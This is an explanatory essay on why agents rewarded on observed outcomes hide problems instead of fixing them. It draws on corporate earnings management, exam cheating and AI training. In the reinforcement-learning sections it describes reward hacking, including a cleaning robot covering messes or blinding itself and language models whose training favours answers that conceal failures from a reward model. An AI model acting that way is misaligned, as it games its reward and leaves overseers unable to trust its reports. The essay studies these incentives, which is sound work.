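# Hiding problems versus fixing them when agents are rewarded on observed outcomes

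## Fixing a problem or hiding it: the basic choice

Many rewards depend on how things look to an evaluator who can't directly see how they are. Investors react to the earnings in a company's accounts, education authorities to exam scores, and governments to the crimes that police forces record. Someone responsible for such a figure can improve it by fixing the underlying problem or by hiding the problem. These three fields provide the evidence on which option people choose, and the same choice now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from rewards.

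*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the choice with a fictional office-cleaning robot whose designers reward it when it sees no messes. The robot can earn that reward by cleaning the floor, but it can earn the same reward by covering each mess with something opaque or switching off its vision. It might even avoid people who could point out kinds of mess it didn't know about. None of this requires a malfunction or malice. The designers wanted a clean office but could only reward what the robot perceives, and the two match only if the robot can see any messes that remain.

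Capping the reward stops an agent from chasing extremely high payoffs, but as Amodei and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes, because the robot then collects no more than the ordinary reward for a clean room. A designer can in principle always write a reward, based on the robot's actions and observations, that matches the real goal exactly, but such a reward often has to track complicated dependencies over long periods, which makes it unusable in practice.

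For a cleaning robot, the *true state* is the dirt on the floor, and the *observed state* is the dirt in its view. *Fixing*, such as cleaning up a stain, improves the observed state by improving the true one. *Hiding*, such as throwing a cloth over the stain, improves the observed state while the true state stays the same or gets worse. *Score-specific effort* falls between the two. It is real work that raises the score much more than it improves what the score is meant to measure, as when a robot polishes only the strip of floor in front of its camera or a teacher drills the most likely exam questions. The robot could also make an *honest report* by signaling that it has found a stain it cannot remove. Whether agents make such reports depends a good deal on what happens to those that do.

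### A simple model

Suppose a good score pays 1, and measure everything else in the same units.

- Fixing costs effort e and works with probability s, so on average it pays s − e.
- Hiding costs c. With probability d, the *detection probability*, someone catches it, and the agent then loses the reward and pays a fine F. On average it pays (1 − d) − dF − c, which is 1 − d(1 + F) − c.
- An honest report pays r, whatever the evaluator gives for bad news.
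- Doing nothing pays 0.

Hiding beats fixing when 1 − d(1 + F) − c is greater than s − e. Rearranging gives

d(1 + F) + c < 1 − s + e.

The left side is the expected loss from detection plus the effort of covering up the problem. The right side combines the chance that a fix fails with the effort of attempting it. The agent hides the problem when the left side is smaller, because hiding is then the easier way to get a good score.

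Suppose e = 0.4, c = 0.1, there is no fine, and fixing works nine times in ten. Fixing then has an expected payoff of 0.5. Hiding has an expected payoff of 0.6 if the evaluator catches 30% of cases and 0.4 if the evaluator catches 50%. The two options are equal at 40%, so in this example raising detection above that level leads the agent to fix the problem instead of hiding it, as advocates of better detection hope.

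Now suppose fixing works only three times in ten. Its payoff is −0.1, so the agent will not attempt it at any level of detection. Hiding still has a payoff of 0.6 or 0.4, but the alternative is now doing nothing, and hiding is better than that until d reaches 0.9. Raising detection from 30% to 50% therefore does not change the agent's behaviour. Raising it above 90% stops the hiding, but the problem remains because the agent does nothing.

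Other terms can partly substitute for d. A fine equal to the reward (F = 1) halves both thresholds, to 20% for the easy problem and 45% for the hard one. Rewarding honest reports also helps with the hard problem. At r = 0.3, the agent prefers reporting to hiding once detection passes 60%, and the evaluator learns of a problem it might otherwise miss. But r should not exceed 0.5, because above that the agent would rather report the easy problem than fix it.

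Score-specific effort is modeled the same way as fixing, with its own amount of effort and chance of success. If drilling takes 0.2 in effort and raises the score nine times in ten, its expected net reward is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for honest teaching. The probability of detection does not affect this reward because drilling breaks no rule.

The model simplifies by assuming that the agent cares only about its payoff, knows all the probabilities and chooses once. A teacher who wants the pupils to learn gains something from fixing the problem that s − e does not include, and a person who dislikes lying has a higher c than the practical work of lying alone would imply. Hidden problems can also grow, so hiding one may be the better choice this year but make it harder to fix next year. The agent still compares fixing with hiding in all these cases, but which option is better for the agent can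 change.

### Targets, effort and falsified reports

Social scientists described this pattern long before it became a concern with robots. By 1969 the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell was warning of "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once social indicators have a public use, in a passage that *Getting the Crime Rate Down* quotes. Campbell (2011), the reprint of a 1976 paper, turned the warning into two "pessimistic laws", which later writers merged into one as Campbell's law. The first is that the more heavily people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and so the observed state. The second is worse because it concerns the true state: heavier use also makes the indicator more likely to distort the process it should monitor.

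Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had few, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently. A well-guarded figure can therefore be less reliable than a poorly guarded one if enough depends on it.

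His second case was police departments, which some jurisdictions judged by the clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A department could raise that rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until the case was solved. Both evasions were hard to detect because nobody else kept a record of the complaints. The departments lacked an *independent check*, a measurement by someone who neither produces the record nor answers for what it shows. There was such a check in Texarkana, where private contractors taught undereducated children and were paid for gains in test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to particular items on the final test. The contractors argued, correctly, that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test.

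Goodhart's law comes from central banking and originally had little to do with cheating. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, the British economist Charles Goodhart recounts that around 1970 he and colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending, since it implied that interest rates alone could control money growth. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but held for a narrower one. Much the same happened in other developed countries, almost always to whichever measure the central bank had chosen. At a conference in 1975, Goodhart wrote in what he calls a jocular footnote that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that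 regularity will collapse".

Goodhart's own explanation for the British case is that the new rules encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive interest rates. The banks falsified nothing, so Goodhart's law is wider than the choice between fixing and hiding. It covers any correlation that fails once people act on it. Amodei and colleagues use the broader, more popular version, in which a metric stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a robot's use of bleach may normally track how much it cleans, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

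*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how an agent divides its effort, which neither law does. In one example, a homeowner hires a builder for a remodel and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The paper assumes that people do not mind working up to a point, so they will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the builder does not care how those hours are divided between speed and detail, and is willing to follow the owner's wishes. A bonus for speed, however small, makes every hour worth more to the builder when spent on speed, so the builder stops paying attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, it is best to pay no bonus. This is true even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

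The model also applies to schools. Critics of pay linked to test scores argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the test, and that a fixed wage would serve pupils better. In the model, the critics are right when both kinds of teaching draw on the same limited attention and only one of them can be measured. The theory is about score-specific effort, and hiding comes up only in a remark that the framework can also handle the manipulation of accounting figures, and in a footnote about a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

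Weaker incentives do not always reduce hiding. In the easy problem above, with detection at 50%, fixing yields 0.5 and hiding 0.4. Suppose the evaluator shrinks the reward for a good score while fixing and hiding take as much effort as before. Once the reward falls below 0.75, hiding becomes the better choice because it takes less effort, and it remains worthwhile until the reward falls to 0.2. Holmstrom and Milgrom avoid this because their builder does some honest work without a reward. A fixed wage has no such benefit with an agent that works only for a reward.

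*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) focuses on hiding. In its model, one party has a known income and does not mind risk. The other has an uncertain income and would like insurance, but can falsify the publicly visible figure at a cost, which is the c of the simple model. For a broad class of cost functions, the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify sets the same payment for all low outcomes, and above some point the payment changes by less than one for one with the outcome. The flat payment removes any motive to move a figure within the low range, and the shallow slope above it can keep the gain from faking below its cost. Preventing falsification therefore makes the contract less responsive to the true outcome. The paper also shows that the parties can sometimes do better with a contract under which some falsification takes place.

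Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, studied that last possibility for tests such as those on car emissions, which manufacturers have beaten with software that cleans up the exhaust only under test conditions. Their costs of falsification include technical expense, fines, lost reputation and the discomfort of lying. The best test in their model sets a pass mark stricter than the real standard and gives some cars below the mark a chance of approval. If approval is worth 1 and faking a certain dirty car's results up to the mark costs its maker 0.7, faking gains the maker 0.3. If the regulator approves such cars 30% of the time without any faking, the maker gains nothing by faking. Makers of cars that meet the real standard but miss the stricter mark do fake their results, which does no harm because the regulator wanted to approve those cars. When the cost of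 faking is high enough, the regulator can reject every dirty car without prompting their makers to fake. When the cost is lower, the regulator has to approve some dirty cars. The partial approval works like r in the simple model, because it gives an agent with bad news some reward for telling the truth.

### Reward models and learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward. The trained model encodes a *policy*, the rule the system uses to choose its actions. For a chatbot, the actions are pieces of text. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but a helpful answer comes with no score, and asking people to rate every attempt would take far too much of their time.

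In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people without special expertise compare pairs of short segments of a system's behaviour. The system learned what to aim for from these comparisons. It solved Atari games and simulated robot movement tasks without access to the true reward, using feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

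Developers of language models adapted the method, now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard form, in which a pretrained model writes alternative answers to a prompt and people mark which of two they prefer. These judgements train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Training adjusts the scores so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which answer people will choose. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts about 95%.

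The reward model then scores the policy's answers in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps towards higher scores. Developers can also repeatedly collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and refit the reward model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes.

Here, the score is the observed state, and what the person needed is the true state. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the answer cannot check whether the code in the answer works or whether the agent ran the test it mentions. This is *partial observation*, in which the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did or caused. If the policy sometimes produces answers that conceal a failure, and these receive higher reward on average than answers that admit it, training makes them more common, even if the policy never calculates payoffs.

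Researchers use *reward hacking* for any case in which a system obtains reward without doing the intended task. Hiding is one form. The examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task, and a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. The second looks more like score-specific effort. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a formal test and illustrates it with a house-cleaning robot. In one case, cleaning the attic is really worth 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together is worth 2, but the designer's stand-in reward counts only the attic. The robot therefore prefers the attic, and it cleans it well. For this robot, a stand-in reward is hackable exactly when it ranks at least one pair of room sets in the opposite order from the true reward.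 The robot has hidden nothing in this case, so evidence of reward hacking is not necessarily evidence of hiding.

Learning the reward from people removes the crudest errors but leaves others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites language models trained with RLHF whose text scored very highly with the reward model but badly with human raters. For some tasks, developers can instead check the result directly, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that such checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can verify, while reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both approaches and a third, which breaks quality into explicit criteria and has a language model judge each one. This third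 approach extends training to open-ended work, but the result depends heavily on how good the judge is.

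## Company earnings before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Companies listed on American stock exchanges report earnings every quarter, and investors compare them with the previous year's earnings and with analysts' forecasts. Managers who expect a shortfall can try to improve the business, or they can raise the reported figure without improving it. Accounting researchers call the second approach *earnings management*. Much of it is legal, and some legal methods can harm a company more than a false entry would.

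### Two ways to find $2 million

A firm's earnings can differ from the cash it receives. If it delivers a machine in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts toward December's earnings. *Accruals* are the entries that make up the difference between earnings and operating cash flow. Many of them depend on managers' estimates of how many customers will never pay, how long equipment will last, or what a lawsuit will cost. If customers owe a firm $100 million and its managers lower their estimate of bad debts from 5% to 3%, earnings rise by $2 million, but the firm receives no extra cash. If the managers actually expect 5% to go unpaid, they have hidden a shortfall.

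Managers can get the same $2 million by changing the firm's operations. They can cancel an advertising campaign, put off maintenance, stop a research project, or offer discounts that bring next year's sales into this one. A manufacturer can also make more than it sells. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and sells 100,000 units. If it makes 100,000, each unit is assigned $100 of fixed cost. If it makes 125,000, each is assigned $80, so the units sold account for only $8 million, and the other $2 million is counted in the value of the unsold stock. Reported earnings go up by $2 million, although the firm has spent money making 25,000 units it hasn't sold.

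Researchers call this *real earnings management* because it changes what the firm does. The accounts contain no false statement, because the firm did cancel the campaign. The practice therefore resembles score-specific effort more than lying. But drilling exam questions teaches pupils at least something, while skipping a repair can leave the firm worse off than if it had never had an earnings target.

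### How a hidden shortfall grows

Reporting earnings early leaves less to report later. Suppose investors expect $50 million a quarter and a firm is heading for $48 million. Its managers reach $50 million by booking sales that belong to the next quarter and are worth $2 million in profit, so the next quarter starts $2 million behind. If that quarter would otherwise have brought in exactly $50 million, they have to take another $2 million from the one after it to meet expectations. A single shortfall can be carried forward this way indefinitely, until a quarter that would otherwise have brought in $52 million makes up for it.

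If the business has instead become weaker and earns $48 million every quarter, the company has to cover a new shortfall each quarter as well as the old borrowing.

| Quarter | True earnings ($m) | Already booked earlier ($m) | Borrowed from next quarter ($m) | Reported earnings ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 3 | 48 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| 4 | 48 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

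An honest report in the first quarter would have shown a miss of $2 million. If the managers stop borrowing in the fourth quarter, they must report $42 million, a miss of $8 million, though the business is no worse than it was at the start. The shortfall they must either report or hide is now four times as large.

Most finance chiefs interviewed for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) said that when managers at a growing firm boost earnings, they hope future growth will absorb the later reversals. The finance chiefs also acknowledged that if the business keeps deteriorating, small decisions can cascade into large write-offs. One described boosting earnings in a recession and letting the reversal arrive during the recovery, when investors would hardly notice it.

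Misreporting often starts with optimism rather than a deliberate lie. Schrand and Zechman (2011), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, examined 49 firms that had faced action over their accounts from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. In about a quarter of the cases, including many of the famous frauds such as Enron and Tyco, the misstatements met the legal standard of intent. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism, and managers then had to misstate on purpose to keep up with it. An executive who expects to earn $52 million next quarter may regard reporting $2 million of it early as a matter of timing.

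In the model in *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2023), a manager doesn't know how good the monitor is at catching manipulation. Each time a manipulation goes unnoticed, the manager thinks getting caught is less likely and manipulates more, so undetected frauds grow steeply. This would explain why discovered misstatements include more very large ones than a bell curve would produce. The data fit both the growth and the learning.

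### The gap just below zero

If managers often push earnings over a benchmark, few companies should report earnings just below it. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases in earnings from the previous year and unusually many small increases. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), defending the finding, point out that the size of the gap below the benchmark varied with the costs and benefits of reaching it. This variation would be less likely if the gap were only a quirk of the data.

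The accounting researchers Durtschi and Easton argued that much of the gap could come from how researchers prepare the data. To compare large and small firms, researchers divide earnings by a measure of size, often market value, but investors value firms with losses differently from firms with profits. Suppose one firm earns a cent per share and its shares trade at $10, while another loses a cent per share and its shares trade at $2. Their scaled earnings are 0.1% and −0.5%, so the loss is now five times as far from zero as the profit. Enough such pairs would create a gap just below zero even if no manager had manipulated earnings. A sample that happened to omit firms with small losses would have the same effect.

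Degiannakis and colleagues tested the scaling explanation with unscaled earnings, using a method that does not require choosing the width of the bands in which firms are counted. The gap remained, which is good evidence against that explanation. It disappeared when they removed the part of earnings they attributed to managers' discretion. This is weaker evidence that discretion caused the gap, because any estimate of discretion contains error, and subtracting a noisy estimate from each firm's earnings would blur the gap whatever its cause.

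A real gap can still have an innocent cause. Van der Stede (2015), in *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses*, points to firms' internal targets. If a firm plans for a small profit and its staff work hard enough to earn it, the firm avoids a small loss by fixing problems. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, examined how firms reached small profits. Their spending and production were unusual in ways consistent with discounts, overproduction and spending cuts, and further tests fitted manipulation better than a sensible response to business conditions. The gap is best read as a sign that managers care a great deal about avoiding a loss and use a mixture of means to do so, but counting firms cannot separate those means.

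### What executives said they would do

Graham and colleagues surveyed 401 financial executives, about a tenth of those they approached, and interviewed 20 in more depth. In one question, they asked what the executive's company might do, within the accounting rules, if it was about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% agreed that it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% that it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Another option was to book revenue now instead of next quarter where the rules allowed either, and 40% agreed that their company would do so. Only 28% agreed that it would draw on reserves set aside earlier, and 8% that it would alter accounting assumptions.

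A second question described a company whose capital costs 12% a year and a project that would return 16% at ordinary risk, so the project is worth taking. It would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expect $1.90. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average when earnings would fall from $2.00 to $1.90, still on target, and at 59% when the same project would lower them from $1.90 to $1.80.

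One weakness of the survey is that executives may find it easier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting an estimate, especially in November 2003, when the researchers ran part of it and accounting scandals were fresh. The question also covered only lawful choices, so the answers provide little evidence about fraud. But the executives had nothing to gain by admitting that they would turn down good projects, and the fall from 80% to 59% is hard to explain without the target.

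The executives preferred real cuts because they were harder to detect. One finance chief explained that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounting but cannot readily challenge decisions taken in the ordinary course of business. Another thought accounting adjustments were the lazy option, since managing earnings through operations is harder and requires knowing the whole organisation.

In the interviews, executives also explained why so few firms simply report a small miss. Investors assume that any well-run company can find a cent or two, so a miss suggests that the company has already used up its hidden reserves. One executive compared it to seeing a single cockroach and inferring that there are hundreds behind the walls. Investors therefore react more strongly to an honest report of a $2 million shortfall than the amount warrants, and the reaction is stronger when more firms manage their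 earnings. Managers also fear for themselves. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," and three-quarters of respondents agreed that managers' concern for their own reputations helps explain the wish to hit targets.

### The Act and the shift to real methods

In July 2002, after scandals at companies including the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act required senior executives to certify their company's accounts personally, and they could have to return incentive pay if the company materially broke the reporting rules. These measures made it riskier for executives to sign off on false figures, but no riskier to cancel an advertising campaign to raise earnings.

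Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, compared accounting manipulation and real manipulation over time. They had data on 8,157 firms from 1987 to 2005 but could not observe managers' intentions directly, so they had to estimate both kinds of manipulation. For accounting manipulation, they estimated how accruals in each industry and year normally depend on a firm's sales growth and its property and equipment. A firm's *abnormal accruals* are the difference between its actual accruals and the amount this relationship predicts. If the predicted accruals are 3% of assets and the actual accruals are 8%, the abnormal accruals are 5% of assets. To measure real manipulation, they estimated abnormal operating cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending in much the same way.

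By this measure, accounting manipulation rose from 1987, peaked in 2000 and 2001, and fell after the Act. Real manipulation declined before the Act and increased after it. The researchers also examined firms likely to have managed their earnings because they had just avoided a loss, just matched the previous year's earnings, or beaten analysts' forecasts by a cent or less. After 2002, such firms used less accounting manipulation and more real manipulation than similar firms had before. Cohen and Zarowin (2008), in *Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management Activities around Seasoned Equity Offerings*, found the same shift around 1,511 sales of new shares by listed companies, when a high share price is especially valuable. This supports the first study but is not independent of it, because the two share an author, use the same kind of measures, and cover nearly the same years.

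Accounting manipulation rose before the Act as top executives' rewards for a high share price grew. By 2001, stock options made up as much as 45% of their compensation. Once Cohen and colleagues controlled for how executives were paid, abnormal accruals in the scandal years no longer stood out. This fits the expectation that such rewards encourage manipulation, although something else may have driven both increases.

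They were also cautious about what caused the fall. Auditors, investors and regulators all became more watchful in 2002, and executives had just seen what happened to Enron's executives. The Act came out of the same events, so comparing the years before and after it cannot isolate its effect. Their index of real manipulation was also already higher in 2000 and 2001, before the Act passed.

Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, compared the drawbacks of each method for managers and found that they used more of whichever had smaller drawbacks for them. An earlier version of her study found more real manipulation where accounting manipulation had greater drawbacks. If the Act made false accounts more dangerous, this pattern would produce a shift toward real manipulation after 2002.

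She also found that managers use the methods in sequence. They have to cut spending before the year ends, but they can still revise estimates between then and publication. For example, managers who expect to be $2 million short might cancel $1.5 million of advertising in November. If sales turn out as expected, they can revise the estimates in January to make up the remaining $0.5 million. If December sales are better than expected, they can leave the estimates alone. Zang found that managers did adjust their accounting manipulation according to how much the real manipulation had achieved. Cohen and Zarowin point out that waiting is risky, because only the accounting methods remain once the year is over, and the shortfall may be larger than they can cover.

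Suppose a manager can meet an earnings target by manipulating the accounts or by cutting research. The effort and risk to the manager add up to 3 for manipulating the accounts and 4 for cutting research, so the manager manipulates the accounts. If a new law raises the first figure to 5, the manager cuts research instead and still meets the target. The law has succeeded in making the accounts accurate, but the shareholders lose a research project.

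### How far to trust the measures

All these trends are in amounts classed as "abnormal", which means only that a formula did not predict them. An abnormal accrual may come from a manager's generous estimate or from a large customer who pays late. Research spending may fall because a manager is trying to meet an earnings target or because a project has finished.

Abnormal accruals pick up manipulation, but they also pick up ordinary business events. Cohen and colleagues checked 12 firms with very high abnormal accruals. More than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges, and the rest had mergers or fast growth in inventory and unpaid bills. These were ordinary events, though managers have some say in when to record them. But all except one of the firms involved in the scandals also ranked at the very top of the distribution of abnormal accruals in the scandal period.

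The measure can also rise over time without any additional manipulation. Because manipulated accruals reverse later, an inflated year leads to a deflated one, so the researchers averaged the absolute differences between actual and predicted accruals. Even honest firms then score above zero, since some land above the prediction and some below it. If business becomes more turbulent, as it did around 2000, those differences grow and the average rises. The separate results for accruals that raised earnings partly address this problem, because most of the decline after the Act came from those accruals.

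The index of real manipulation is less reliable. In the 2007 version of the paper, it is a simple sum of three standardised measures. Overproduction should raise abnormal production costs, while cutting research should lower abnormal spending, so a firm that does both can score near zero. Firms that had narrowly reached a benchmark are the most likely manipulators, but they scored lower on the index than other firms both before and after the Act. Their scores did rise after 2002, and the argument for substitution uses that rise.

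Managers can also learn what researchers, and presumably auditors, look for. Kama (2013) argues that firms can turn accruals into cash so that their accruals look normal for their sales again. If so, a fall in abnormal accruals would partly reflect better concealment.

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, re-examined the study by Cohen and colleagues, changing the sample, the model and the definitions one after another and adding years after 2005. They had mixed success reproducing the original results. Many of the conclusions held, but the two time trends were sensitive to some of these choices, and the trade-off between the methods was weaker after the Act than before it. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* differs more sharply from Cohen and colleagues' study. It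 found that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, but accounting manipulation later returned to its old level while real manipulation stayed down.

The evidence that managers replaced false estimates with harmful cuts is therefore stronger for individual managers than for the economy as a whole. Executives described making this choice, and the managers in Zang's study chose between the two methods by weighing their drawbacks. It is unclear whether American firms as a group made the switch after 2002, or to what extent. If accounting manipulation did return to its old level, fear after the scandals may have mattered more than the rules.

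### How much fraud goes undetected

Enforcement figures count only detected frauds, but calculating the probability of detection also requires an estimate of undetected ones. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to make that estimate.

Andersen had audited Enron, along with about a fifth of large listed American companies. When Enron's fraud came out in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients fell under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for fraud. Journalists and investors betting on falling share prices looked for it at the same companies. Managers had not expected this scrutiny, so they could not have behaved better in advance. The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, among 353 former Andersen clients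 and 2,404 other firms.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. Under these assumptions, if investigators find fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and at 2% of the others, the true rate was 6% in both groups, and ordinary scrutiny caught one fraud in three.

The actual ratio depended on what counted as fraud. It was 0.29 for securities frauds exposed by auditors, 0.34 for corrections of past accounts beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases. The researchers put most weight on the first two, which new auditors were best placed to find. Combining them gives a detection probability of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

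To test the first assumption, they compared the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures of detected or suspected fraud, and Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had passed, and found no statistically significant difference. These results suggest that Andersen's clients were not simply more prone to fraud, and that the new auditors uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than frauds that would have come out a little later anyway.

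The second assumption is surely false. If some frauds stayed hidden even at former Andersen clients, or if auditors everywhere became stricter after Enron, the ordinary detection rate was lower than a third. The estimate could also be too low, because a new auditor anxious to keep its distance from Andersen might have demanded corrections to judgements that another auditor would have accepted. The sample for the first category is also small, with only 21 cases.

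In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the detection rate the study uses, gives its main estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit such fraud each year, with a range of 7% to 14%. The detection rate for securities fraud in general, 0.47, would give about 7%. These are alleged frauds, which companies settled before any court ruled on intent.

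Dyck and colleagues estimated that fraud cost $254 billion in 2004, or about $25 billion for every 1% of companies committing it. Complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost about $20 billion a year, so the Act would pay for itself if it kept one company in a hundred from starting a fraud. This calculation leaves out the loss from research and maintenance that managers may cut once falsifying accounts becomes too dangerous. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* tries to measure this loss, using the same disputed idea of abnormal operations. It finds that the growth of real earnings management after the Act reduced the value of firms, and that investors were slow to notice.

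## Test scores when schools mark their own exams

From the 1980s, American states and school districts attached growing consequences to test scores. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every state to rate its schools by pupils' results. As with company accounts, the people being judged often helped produce the record, because teachers ran the exams and in some places marked them.

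A school that needs better scores can fix the problem by teaching the subject better. It can also drill pupils on the kinds of question that usually come up, which is score-specific effort. Or it can hide the problem by altering answers or leaving weak pupils out of the count. Suppose 20 pupils average 50 marks and the weakest five average 30. If the school exempts those five from the exam, its average rises to almost 57, though no pupil has learned anything more.

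### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Each May, pupils in Chicago's public elementary schools sat the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. Afterwards, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray pencil marks and darkening faint answers before sending them for scanning. Anyone doing this could also change a wrong answer to a right one. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) uses individual answers from 1993 to 2000 to estimate how often adults cheated. Jacob and Levitt couldn't distinguish altered sheets from answers teachers gave out during the exam, so their estimate covers both.

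One sign of cheating was a large jump in scores that didn't last. Pupils keep most of what they really learn, but marks that a teacher pencilled in disappear at the next honest exam. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its gain that year, and again by the same pupils' gain the year after. They squared the first rank, squared 1 minus the second, and added the results, so a higher total was more suspicious. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.10 gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, which gives only 1.06.

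The other sign was in the answers themselves. From pupils' backgrounds and their scores in earlier and later years, the researchers predicted how likely each pupil was to choose each answer. They then looked for four patterns that honest pupils rarely produce:

- an improbable block of identical answers, such as a whole class of weak pupils getting the last five questions right, when those are usually the hardest
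- answers that match across the class throughout the test
- answers that match closely on a few questions but not on the rest
- pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who have the same total.

A class can have odd answers or an odd score jump without cheating. In most of the data, classes with somewhat odd answers were only slightly more likely to have odd score jumps, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, odd jumps suddenly became far more common. Jacob and Levitt used the pattern in the rest of the data to predict how many of these classes would have odd jumps by chance, and counted any beyond that number as cheating. If the pattern predicts 20 classes with both signs and there are 100, the estimate is 80 cheating classes. They estimated that adults cheated on at least one of the four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year,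 depending on where they set their thresholds.

The true share is probably higher. When the researchers altered real answer data by correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, their method caught only 4% of cases. It caught 50% to 60% when they corrected six answers for half the class. Scores vary so much from year to year that a modest boost to a weak class doesn't stand out. False alarms were rare. The method flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who had raised scores by as much as the six-answer corrections did.

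In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. The district could dismiss or reassign the whole staff of a school that failed to improve. Chicago also began requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score to move up. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65 points. Those are large increases, because by this strict measure only 1.1% of classes cheated on a given test. Classes well above average were at little risk from either rule and showed no significant change in cheating.

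Teachers also cheated less where cheating was harder or less useful. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher had to keep track of two sets of correct answers. It was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the exam to their own pupils. In classes where teachers cheated, they were less likely to alter the sheets of pupils whose scores didn't count. These are correlations, and the classes may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of them.

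### The retest

In spring 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt check their method on new exams (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Specially trained district staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three or four weeks after the original. They guarded the answer sheets closely, so the check was independent. The table gives the reading results, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

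| Classes | Gain on the original exam | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusually large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Random choice (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

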